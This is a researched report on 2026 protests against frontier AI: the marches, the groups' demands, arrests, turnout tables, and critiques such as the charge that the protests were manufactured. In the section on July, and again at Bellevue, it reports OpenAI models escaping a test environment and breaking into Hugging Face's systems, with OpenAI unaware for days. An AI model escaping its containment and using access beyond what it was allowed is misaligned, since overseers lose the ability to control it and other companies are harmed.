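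Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but blamed the movement's message. When prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, Weiss-Blatt argued, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower turns to extreme action. Weiss-Blatt saw an earlier warning in the lockdown at OpenAI the previous November, when callers told police that Sam Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices.

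The worry is reasonable, because someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone and that lawful protest isn't working may start to see violence as self-defence. People inside the movement had said something similar after Kirchner disappeared. But neither case shows how much the groups' words contributed, and Moreno-Gama could have met the same warnings elsewhere, including from the heads of the AI companies. The groups cannot drop the subject of extinction without hiding the main reason many of their members protest. But they can avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence supports and keep telling supporters that violence is wrong and would not stop AI.

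Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring their concerns could make violence more likely. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines. Sizemore similarly said that Stop AI's nonviolent work now mattered even more, "to give people something other than violence to do".

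## May to September 2026: the San Francisco march and calls for an emergency response

On Saturday 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, had assembled a coalition of 13 groups and again asked chief executives for a conditional pause. About two dozen people came two months later, when Stop the AI Race asked the city to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause without waiting for anyone else.

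### The march of 11 July

Four days before the march, Trazzi expected about 200 people. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The July march was therefore probably at least as big as the one in March, which had nearly 200 people by the highest estimate. The figures are too vague to show whether the movement had grown much between the two.

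The marchers met at noon outside OpenAI in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street drawbridge and walked past the Giants' stadium to Anthropic, next to the Transbay Transit Center. They finished at Google DeepMind, whereas the March route had ended at xAI. Trazzi had announced speeches by Nate Soares, David Krueger and Will Fithian, all on the March programme, and was looking for more speakers from the other groups.

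Sloan found the mood "goofy and polite" and was delighted by the marching band. Under the sky bridge at OpenAI's headquarters, marchers held up a giant orange sign reading "PAUSE AI". Another banner read "AI is not inevitable". The organisers had promised a police escort for the whole route, so people could walk down the middle of the street with far less risk than Stop AI's blockaders had accepted.

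The marchers passed the stadium during a Giants game. Sloan thought most of the fans inside would agree with the marchers more than with the AI companies. Polls since 2023 make that plausible, though the fans had not joined the march.

### What the marchers asked for

Stop The AI Race had hardly changed its demand in four months. Its event page listed only the conditional pause that Campbell had reported in March.

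Trazzi's own summary differed slightly in that he wanted the chief executives to promise to "stop developing more powerful models" if all their major rivals, and China, did too. "Stop" sounds more final than "pause", but the promise was still conditional. The group's wording already covered Chinese labs, so the mention of China may only have spelled this out. If Trazzi meant the Chinese government, however, the promise would take effect only once a state had agreed to hold its companies back, which would bring it close to the treaty PauseAI wants.

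Trazzi marched again because chief executives had started to say what they "expect" to do, which he did not count as a commitment. He seems to have had in mind statements like one Sloan quotes from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research body. The institute thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and it planned research on systems that would let developers check whether others had stopped. It wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

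Sloan thought this statement reflected the spirit of the marchers' demand, but Trazzi's objection is fair. Anthropic could change its expectations without breaking its word, and the expectation applies only once somebody has built the verification systems. However, the institute had considered the danger that a developer might use a coordinated slowdown to get ahead in secret, a danger the marchers addressed only with the word "credibly".

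Sloan argued that people should take years over AI because it is powerful, nobody really understands how it works, and its effects on the economy and on people's minds are very hard to plan for. Sloan's own case for a pause did not depend on human extinction. Sloan also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who often made the point that even if development stopped immediately, businesses and researchers would be busy for decades with the models they already have.

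Sloan thinks even the most enthusiastic accelerationists accept these facts. Many probably do, but they draw a different conclusion. A pause would delay any medical treatment that a future model could find and existing models cannot, even if people still had much to learn about the existing models. Clark's point suggests that a pause would have smaller drawbacks, but it would still have some.

### Other causes, and the companies' own employees

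Before the July march, Scott Alexander predicted that about half of the participants would come from groups opposed to data centres. He said the other half would come from "our conspiracy", a joking reference to people who already feared superintelligence. He thought the march had to work this way and told readers not to be surprised.

One supporter, writing to persuade hesitant people to come, similarly warned that they would meet nurses, artists and climate campaigners, as well as people who worried about data centres' water use or child suicide, or who refused to use AI at all. None of these concerns was part of the formal demand. The supporter's own argument for a conditional pause was that AI might make human labour worthless, concentrate power in a few hands or cause a catastrophe.

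Jobs therefore mattered to both halves of the coalition, but in different ways. A pause would help people who fear that future models will do all human work. It would do much less for an illustrator who has already lost commissions, because existing models would stay in use. The illustrator might get more from a law on training data or from compensation, but the marchers did not ask the chief executives for either.

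The supporter particularly wanted employees of the AI companies to come. The supporter told those worried about their careers that an employer was unlikely to reject anyone for attending, that California law gave some protection, and that each person in a group of ten colleagues would attract less attention than one attending alone. Some employees also feared being called hypocrites, but the supporter thought their position was an advantage because a nurse or an artist could not say, "I'm building them; and I'm still asking you to slow down."

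This approach was much friendlier than that of the QuitGPT protesters in March, who had told OpenAI's employees to quit, or of Holly Elmore, who thinks it is wrong to work for the companies at all. It also suits a conditional pause, because an engineer can want every company to stop and still believe that one resignation would change nothing. Nobody seems to have counted how many employees marched.

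### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter

On 28 July, 17 days after the march, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories, who numbered 1,134 according to The Next Web, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They acknowledged that no company or country would slow down on its own. Some of the chief executives whom the marchers had been trying to persuade also signed, so signing was much safer for an employee than joining the march.

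The letter came too late to have prompted the July march, and there is no evidence that the march inspired the letter. Fortune linked the alarm at the companies to the breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and got into the site's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and had already reported it to law enforcement by the time OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing days later.

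That delay is one of the more worrying details, because plans for a safe pause, or for safe development, depend on a company knowing what its models are doing. For several days, OpenAI did not know that its models had entered another company's computers. Axios reported that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that OpenAI might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

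Some researchers who signed the letter went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. His warning also applies to the US government, which the signatories had asked for help.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". His opposition was also a problem for Stop the AI Race, because its conditional pause would start only if every major lab joined, and the group could hardly exclude Meta.

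### August: arrests in Washington and a song in Bellevue

On the afternoon of 10 August, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that they unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours. Police then arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, compared with three arrests at Stop AI's blockade in February 2025.

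QuitGPT and the climate group Sunrise Movement organised the occupation. It was one of a series of actions in more than 20 states that month calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, a student organiser, worried about finding work after college, about clean drinking water, and about elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech". Several signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator".

The students took risks much like those of Stop AI's blockaders, but they were protesting about money and political power and did not ask for a halt to frontier AI. The two causes overlap in Congress, where politicians who owed less to AI companies might be more willing to restrain them.

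On Friday 14 August, protesters walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, carrying balloons and wearing hot pink vests that labelled them as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI", a reference to the OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment in July. Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, described the protest as the local stop of a national campaign against AI expansion.

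This is the clearest case that summer of protesters citing a particular incident as their reason. For three years PauseAI had asked passers-by to imagine an AI system escaping human control, and now the Bellevue protesters could sing about one that had escaped its test. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, and a much smaller company contained the damage. The incident supports a narrower claim than PauseAI's. It shows that developers can lose track of their models, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable one.

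### Robots outside a ministry in Warsaw

On 7 September about 30 robots, some humanoid and others shaped like dogs, waved flags and marched in circles outside Poland's digital affairs ministry. Loudspeakers played slogans including "Defend workplaces" and "Don't wait, regulate". The Straits Times' *Robots take to Warsaw streets to protest rampant AI* (2026), an AFP news agency report, names the organiser as Democratism, an initiative that wants public debate about how AI and robots affect jobs. Euronews' *Robot revolt?* (2026) attributes the protest to a Polish company.

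The organisers wanted stricter rules on AI and protection for workers. Their slogans were not about frontier models or a pause. The number of machines, 30, is not a measure of how many Poles were worried.

### An "AI Emergency" in San Francisco

Around 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI race to slow down. Within days Trazzi announced a "rapid-response" march for Thursday 17 September. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had spent the past week advocating government intervention, and that the US government had not yet responded. He therefore wanted San Francisco's mayor and its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an AI Emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city.

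Trazzi gave only the chief executives' appeals as a reason to march. He didn't mention the employees' letter or the breach at Hugging Face, though his call for "a full pacing" of frontier AI echoes the letter's title. Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that OpenAI had also just postponed its stock market debut, but Trazzi didn't give that as a reason either.

This was a bigger change in the group's position than any between March and July. Until then, Stop the AI Race had asked company leaders only for a conditional promise. Now it wanted a government to make the companies in one city pause, even if companies elsewhere did not.

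The new demand could make San Francisco a less convenient place to build frontier AI, but it could not stop development elsewhere, a weakness the old demand was designed to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop in San Francisco while Google DeepMind continued in London and Chinese labs continued in China. The demand would also be difficult to enforce, because OpenAI could move researchers to Bellevue and companies train their largest models in data centres outside the city.

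Trazzi may have cared less about a declaration's legal effect than about getting some public authority to act first. A declaration by the companies' home city would have made news around the world and tested whether Amodei and Altman meant it when they said they wanted governments to intervene. The city is not known to have made one.

Organisers planned to rally at OpenAI at 9am, march to Anthropic for a second rally at 10.45am, and reach City Hall by 11.30am. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters that morning. It was the last day of Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce.

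Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, places a march outside OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday, a day later. This was probably the same march with the wrong date, because the marchers also demanded an emergency response and their two stops match the first two on Trazzi's route for Thursday.

The turnout was perhaps a tenth of July's. Trazzi had given people only a few days' notice and chosen a working morning. About a dozen people had come to a Monday-morning protest in San Francisco in May 2024, so the low turnout need not mean that interest had collapsed. The advantage of a weekday over a Saturday was that the employees Trazzi wanted to join the march were more likely to be at the office.

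| Date (2026) | Place | Called by | Main demand | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and allied groups | conditional pause | "hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| 10 August | OpenAI's lobbying office, Washington | Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | more than 30, with 13 arrests (Wilkins) |
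| 14 August | OpenAI, Bellevue | a national campaign | opposition to AI expansion | no figure found |
| 7 September | digital affairs ministry, Warsaw | Democratism | AI regulation and protection of jobs | about 30 robots (The Straits Times) |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | city emergency and an enforced pause | about two dozen (Torrez) |

Stop the AI Race turned from companies to governments that autumn. KQED reported that a much broader coalition did the same in October, taking its demand for a freeze to Congress.

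### The charge that the protests were manufactured

Eastman's article appeared on 21 September on Legal Insurrection, a conservative website. Eastman put "protests" in quotation marks and grouped the events in San Francisco, Bellevue and Warsaw as a "manufactured" panic. He described the San Francisco marchers as "a small but vocal contingent" with dire warnings of rogue agents and human extinction. The headline cited T-shirts and marching robots as signs that it was all staged.

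The description fits Warsaw well, since an organisation supplied the robots and played the slogans through loudspeakers. It fits the American protests badly, because matching clothes and balloons show only that somebody planned the event, as protest organisers usually do. To show that a protest was manufactured in Eastman's sense, a critic would have to find people who were paid to attend or a hidden sponsor. The three events also had different organisers and demands, which is evidence against a single campaign.

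The July march had a band and a police escort on overtime, and even Sloan, who loved the band, wondered who had paid for it. In his calls to march, Trazzi did not explain how the group was funded. A sympathiser could reasonably want to know, especially since the group asks companies to be open about their plans.

More is known about the finances of PauseAI, whose name was on the giant sign outside OpenAI. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, so an established nonprofit arguably helps keep the street movement going, though the amounts are small. When a reader asked about the group's finances, Fournes, its chief executive, welcomed a "significant donation" that would keep it running for about two more months. If the money ran out, PauseAI planned to go back to relying on volunteers.

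The low turnout on 17 September is evidence against the charge. A sponsor who could manufacture a crowd would presumably have brought more than two dozen people to a march past two closely watched companies, in a week when their chief executives' warnings were already in the news. The numbers look more like those of a small group that can bring out a few hundred supporters on a sunny Saturday with enough notice, but far fewer on a Thursday morning.

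Eastman also criticized the protesters' fears. Their warnings about extinction are still forecasts, which readers can reasonably doubt, but their warnings about rogue agents had a basis in something that had happened two months earlier.

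## October to December 2026: a national walkout and Anthropic's stock market debut

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, students walked out of class and joined other activists at rallies across the United States to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) put the total at 50 cities and college campuses combined. Irreplaceable, the group that called the walkout, was less than three months old.

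On 5 October a small group held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, as a photograph in Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) shows. Irreplaceable wanted Congress to act rather than city councils.

### Irreplaceable's coalition

Several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August. KQED reported that they wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation.

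Most of the partners they found were established campaign groups. Besides the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Public Citizen, Irreplaceable listed the Women's March, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, youth organisations such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, and community organisers such as New York Communities for Change. Stop the AI Race was one of the few partners dedicated to campaigning about AI. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI were not on the list.

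These partners could reach far more people than the older AI groups. PauseAI had just over 600 members in September 2025, while National Nurses United represents more than 200,000 nurses. But an organisation can endorse a walkout without asking its members to do anything, and the reports from 20 October describe students leaving class but don't mention nurses walking out.

Irreplaceable relied heavily on statements by people who build frontier AI. It quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment methods, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. It also quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI, the September appeals by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic that month, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly".

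Two senators appeared beside them. Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the companies were in a blind race to build a "death machine". Bernie Sanders of Vermont said it was irresponsible for society to let the companies make their products more advanced. Sanders had just introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The bill was close to what PauseAI had wanted since 2023.

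### The walkout on 20 October

In San Francisco, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's office. Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable, which had 22 partners, led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke. KQED quoted signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", which had little to do with Hubinger's fears.

The walkout went better on at least one campus. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying mathematics, computer science and social sciences, worried that AI would take coding and other entry-level jobs from graduates. Another senior, Zoe Marks, complained that people could no longer write a basic essay without AI. Students also walked out at Fordham University, where student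 Quincy Aust called AI dangerous and unregulated.

Dolinsky's worry is a reason to slow AI development. Marks is worried about tools students already have, so a college's rules on essays might help more than an act of Congress.

Boston had one of the more ambitious plans. The Massachusetts AI Action Network, which sponsored the event, expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts to meet professors, workers and other residents outside the State House from 1pm to 3pm. There is no attendance count.

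The figure of 50 places probably came from Irreplaceable, and it's hard to check. Shortly before the walkout, Irreplaceable still listed 22 sites in 12 states and Washington as "Details coming soon". Nineteen of them were universities. Some of these walkouts may have been tiny or never happened, as with several cities on PauseAI's earlier lists. Two local reports are not enough to estimate a national total, though about 1,200 people would have taken part if all 50 places had matched San Francisco's turnout.

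### A freeze and a pause

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign brought as many as a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year. In *Freeze AI!*, published less than a month before the walkout, Lovely (2026) looked to that movement for lessons about AI.

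Forsberg's demand was simple to chant but also exact, naming two countries and three activities. Irreplaceable's demand was also simple, but less exact. Its organisers and local partners described the freeze in slightly different ways, and none of the descriptions gives a threshold above which a model would be covered.

| | The October freeze | PauseAI's pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would stop | AI development, threshold not specified | training of the most powerful general-purpose models |
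| Who would order it | Congress | governments, through an international treaty |
| When it would end | when the public and Congress had set rules | when models could be shown to be safe |
| Main reasons | jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety | loss of control over AI and human extinction |

The most important difference is when the freeze would end. PauseAI's proposal would keep the pause in place until researchers solved alignment, even if a government passed excellent laws on jobs, water and elections. Under the October demand, as KQED described it, the halt was meant to give the public and Congress time to set guardrails. Congress could do that in a year, and companies could then resume training models that they did not know how to control. The freeze might also continue after researchers had solved alignment if Congress could not agree on what to do about jobs.

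The two demands also cover different systems. PauseAI would exempt narrow software, such as a program that finds tumours on scans. A literal freeze on "AI development" would stop work on that program too. Presumably few of the students wanted this, and a bill would have to specify which systems it covered.

The vague demands probably helped Irreplaceable recruit partners, but politicians could easily satisfy them with minor measures. News 12 Westchester described the students as calling for new restrictions, guardrails and stronger regulation. A member of Congress could vote for a modest law on AI in schools and truthfully call it a new restriction.

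In Boston the organisers called for a "national" freeze, which would have been a larger departure from the nuclear campaign. Forsberg wanted both superpowers to stop together, partly because few Americans would have accepted halting alone. A national AI freeze would hold back OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while Chinese companies continued. Its supporters could reply that the leading companies are American, so stopping them would slow frontier development even if no other country joined. That argument weakens as Chinese companies get closer, and it would fail once they caught up.

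### 14 November: marches for a treaty between the United States and China

Stop the AI Race addressed this problem at its next protest, on Saturday 14 November, by asking President Trump and President Xi Jinping for a treaty. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The figure comes from Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news agency AFP.

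The two presidents were due to meet the following Thursday, around a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The protesters wanted them to negotiate a ban on developing superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi told the crowd that American and Chinese companies might soon build an AI clever enough to kill everyone there. One protester carried a placard saying that nobody wins a race to a cliff, and others chanted for a slower pace and against a war of robots.

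Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, argued for a treaty on the grounds that OpenAI would get ahead if Anthropic alone slowed down, and China would get ahead if the United States alone did. A conditional pause addresses the first problem. The second is harder because Trazzi's group had no way to march to the Chinese companies' offices, and China's government might not let those companies commit to a conditional pause anyway.

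The treaty was the group's third main demand since July, after the conditional pause and the San Francisco "AI Emergency". It follows quite naturally from the conditional pause. PauseAI had made the connection in February, when it called public statements by the chief executives of the top three AI companies the first step towards a global treaty. By November Amodei and Altman were asking for government action themselves, so the group had less to gain from asking them again for a promise.

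A treaty between two countries is also a smaller request than PauseAI's, which would involve every member of the United Nations. Most frontier companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments would cover nearly all frontier development. It would still need inspectors and a definition of superintelligence that could be applied before anyone had built one. Companies that wanted to continue could also move to other countries, unless the two governments pressed those countries to join.

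#### The march in Paris

The Paris organisers chose a route that reflected the demand. Pause IA, PauseAI's French branch, and Stop the AI Race called people to the Place de la Concorde, near the American embassy, at 11am. According to *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, a listing on the French activist calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, marchers would follow the Seine to the Alma bridge, rally near the Chinese embassy on Avenue George V at noon, and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

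The route made the demand easy to understand without a speech. The French technology site Clubic covered it a week in advance, and Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, called it highly symbolic. The route also suited the protesters' position better than the entrance to OpenAI's office did, because they were addressing two governments and could walk between the two embassies in Paris.

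L'Agenda Militant Indépendant also announced marches in New York and Washington for the same day, and the organisers' plans included Toronto and Montreal. The Paris listing stressed the importance of a large turnout, but San Francisco is the only one of the six cities with a turnout figure.

No treaty on superintelligence had followed by early December. One Saturday of marches was unlikely to add a subject to the agenda of a meeting five days later, since governments usually settle such agendas well in advance. The date was more useful for getting attention, because journalists were already writing about Trump and Xi.

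### San Francisco, 19 November: a ban on recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Thursday when Trump and Xi were due to meet. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) described the sale as the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people rallied outside the company's headquarters on Howard Street.

Coxon was there, ten weeks after resigning from the company. David Krueger, the computer science professor who had spoken at the QuitGPT rally in March, gave a speech. The protesters' worries ranged from a stock market bubble to the possibility that companies were doing their research with models they could not control.

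That last worry led to the main demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The ban is narrower than a pause, because a company could obey it and still train a larger model next year, as long as people did the research. It is meant to keep progress at a pace that human researchers can achieve and follow, so that there is time to notice when something goes wrong.

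The protesters wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to decide what counts. KQED described it as AI autonomously designing and building its successor, which had not fully happened yet. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) used a wider definition that included AI systems refining themselves. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so a ban based on the wider definition might outlaw much of their current work.

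A workable rule would have to fall between the two. It might require a person to approve each experiment, but a researcher could comply by approving hundreds of proposals a day without reading them. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell who came up with the ideas behind a training run than to detect the run itself.

#### The arrests

By 2.30pm, when most of the crowd had left, police had handcuffed four people for blocking the front doors to the lobby. Officers dragged one of them away while the remaining protesters chanted "Stop AI!" The police then lined up in front of the entrance, and members of Stop AI kept walking around the building with signs. Mark Moreno, a police lieutenant, told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

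One of them was Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder who had gone on hunger strike outside the same building the year before. He was held in jail without bond in December 2025 after returning to OpenAI, but this time he faced only a ticket.

The blockade had a better audience than the one in February 2025, when Stop AI members chained the doors of an OpenAI office that was closed for the weekend. Anthropic's listing fell on a working day, and reporters had come to see how the company's home city reacted. The four protesters blocking the doorway could not affect the listing itself, which took place on an exchange in New York.

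### Why protesters chose a company that agreed with them

In September Amodei had written, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Pho reported that Anthropic had warned in its listing paperwork of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if advanced AI acted by itself without adequate safeguards. According to KQED, Anthropic says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

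Anthropic had stated these fears in a legal document, so the protesters did not have to persuade anyone that the fears were worth taking seriously. They objected that the company kept building the technology and was now raising a record sum from the public as it did so. Reichstadter had made the same complaint the year before, when he asked Amodei to justify endangering people's lives.

Pho went further and described the warning as part of the selling point, because a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity might also justify a trillion-dollar valuation. Some investors may well have read it that way. Legal requirements could also explain the warning. American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the main risks to their business, and lawyers advise them to leave nothing out because shareholders can sue over known dangers that the company hid. Given what Amodei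 had already said in public, the filing would have looked odd without the warning.

Anthropic has answered the charge of hypocrisy the same way for years. It thinks powerful AI is probably coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Raising money is consistent with that view, because staying at the frontier is expensive.

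An obvious weakness of the argument is that every company in the race can use it. Each one that stays at the frontier for this reason gives the others a stronger reason to hurry. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is racing reluctantly, and the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February would have helped them do so.

Going public may also make it harder for Anthropic to stop frontier AI development. Its private investors already expected a return, but the company now has many more shareholders, and employees whose savings depend on its share price. If the chief executive announced a pause, anyone watching the market would see that price fall within minutes.

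A public company must disclose more than a private one, and the protesters' best quotation came from a document that Anthropic had to file to sell shares. If the most candid company becomes the easiest one to protest against, other chief executives could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Still, it seems reasonable to ask more of a company that says it sees the danger than of one that denies it.

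### New York, 19 November: pensions and military work

A separate group, Stop Funding Billionaires, protested the same day at the Nasdaq's building in Times Square, where several protesters rushed to block the front door. Police arrested at least four of them, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). The New York group was protesting mainly about money, but the two protests are easy to confuse because they had similar numbers of arrests.

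Many Americans save for retirement through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a fixed list. When a very large company joins the list, the funds have to buy its shares at the market price, whatever their managers think of it. Stop Funding Billionaires argued that Anthropic's early investors and insiders could sell at a high price, leaving these slower funds holding the shares if the price fell. Jose Gonzalez, an activist with the group, said teachers, firefighters and civil servants would pay for the loss. Wilkins blamed rule changes under the Trump administration for letting companies like Anthropic enter pension funds so quickly.

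The mechanism is real, but the harm it does depends on what happens to the share price. Wilkins treated a crash as nearly certain, citing warnings from the head of the International Monetary Fund and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nobody can know in advance whether the shares will crash, and if they rise, the same teachers and firefighters will gain.

The New York protesters also objected to Anthropic's work for the armed forces, which had used Claude in the war against Iran. One of those arrested, who did not give a name, accused companies like Anthropic of profiting from "atrocities" by the military and by ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. As an example of surveillance at home, the protester cited Flock, another company, which sells cameras that read number plates. Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contract in February after refusing to allow mass surveillance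 of Americans, so the complaint about surveillance fits Anthropic somewhat less well than the complaint about the war.

There was some overlap with the autumn's other protests. Gonzalez also belonged to New York Communities for Change, one of Irreplaceable's partners, and the arrested protester's first demand was to "freeze reckless AI development". In San Francisco, too, some people outside Anthropic's offices were worried about a bubble.

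But the two fears are in tension, because people who expect a bubble to burst think Anthropic may be worth much less than investors paid, while those who fear recursive self-improvement think its technology may become dangerously capable. The remedies can also conflict. A freeze on AI development would probably cut the value of Anthropic's shares, and some of the loss would fall on the pension savers whom the New York group wanted to protect.

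### The protests of the autumn

Four of the autumn's protests have a turnout figure, and three of those four took place in San Francisco.

| Date (2026) | Place | Called by | Main demand | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 October | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable and partners | freeze on AI development | about two dozen (KQED) |
| 20 October | SUNY Purchase, New York | Irreplaceable and partners | freeze on AI development | dozens (News 12 Westchester) |
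| 20 October | State House, Boston | Irreplaceable and the Massachusetts AI Action Network | freeze on AI development | no figure found |
| 14 November | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | treaty banning superintelligence | about 150 (Skai.gr) |
| 14 November | Paris | Pause IA and Stop the AI Race | treaty to stop the AI race | no figure found |
| 14 November | Washington, New York, Toronto and Montreal | coordinated with the San Francisco march | treaty to stop the AI race | no figure found |
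| 19 November | Anthropic, San Francisco | organiser unclear; Stop AI took part | ban on recursive self-improvement | more than 100, with 4 arrests (Pho) |
| 19 November | Nasdaq, New York | Stop Funding Billionaires | protection for pension savers, no bailout and a freeze | no figure found, at least 4 arrests (Wilkins) |

No further protest against frontier AI has come to light between 20 November and 6 December.

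## How turnout changed

On Saturday 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people marched from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street to demand a pause on the most advanced AI systems. PauseAI called it its largest rally yet, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The highest credible count for any earlier protest was 500, given by Pull the Plug for the London march in February. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS also put the November crowd at about 1,000, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Neither article identifies who counted the crowd, and both may have taken the figure from PauseAI.

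Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI's first London protest, outside Google DeepMind in May 2023. Joseph Miller, now PauseAI UK's director, joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

Most of the protests in between have no count at all. These are the main ones that do.

| Date | Place | Trigger | Turnout | Source of the count |
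| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | calls for a pause after GPT-4 | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | 5 | Politico |
| 24 May 2023 | University College London | Sam Altman's talk | about 6 | Kahn |
| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | release of model weights | 25 | Elmore |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco | Bletchley Park summit | 30 to 40 | an attendee |
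| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | OpenAI's military-use rule | "dozens" | VentureBeat |
| 13 May 2024 | London | Seoul summit | about 20 | Gordon |
| 13 May 2024 | San Francisco | Seoul summit | about 12 | KQED |
| 9 February 2025 | London | Paris summit | about 20 | Jones |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 60 | a July 2025 roundup |
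| 23 February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | PauseAI's conference | about 100 | counter unknown |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | no single event known | about 300 | PauseAI and Transformer |
| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | 36 to 75 | Platformer (low), Snappr (high) |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | nearly 200 | exchange4media |
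| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | no firm promises from chief executives | "hundreds" | Hunter |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | chief executives' calls for government action | about 24 | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | national walkout | about 24 | KQED |
| 14 November 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | meeting of Trump and Xi | about 150 | Skai.gr |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Anthropic's stock market debut | more than 100 | Pho |
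| 21 November 2026 | London | no single event known | about 1,000 | Mills and CiudadCCS |
| 5 December 2026 | London | no single event known | "hundreds" | Mills |

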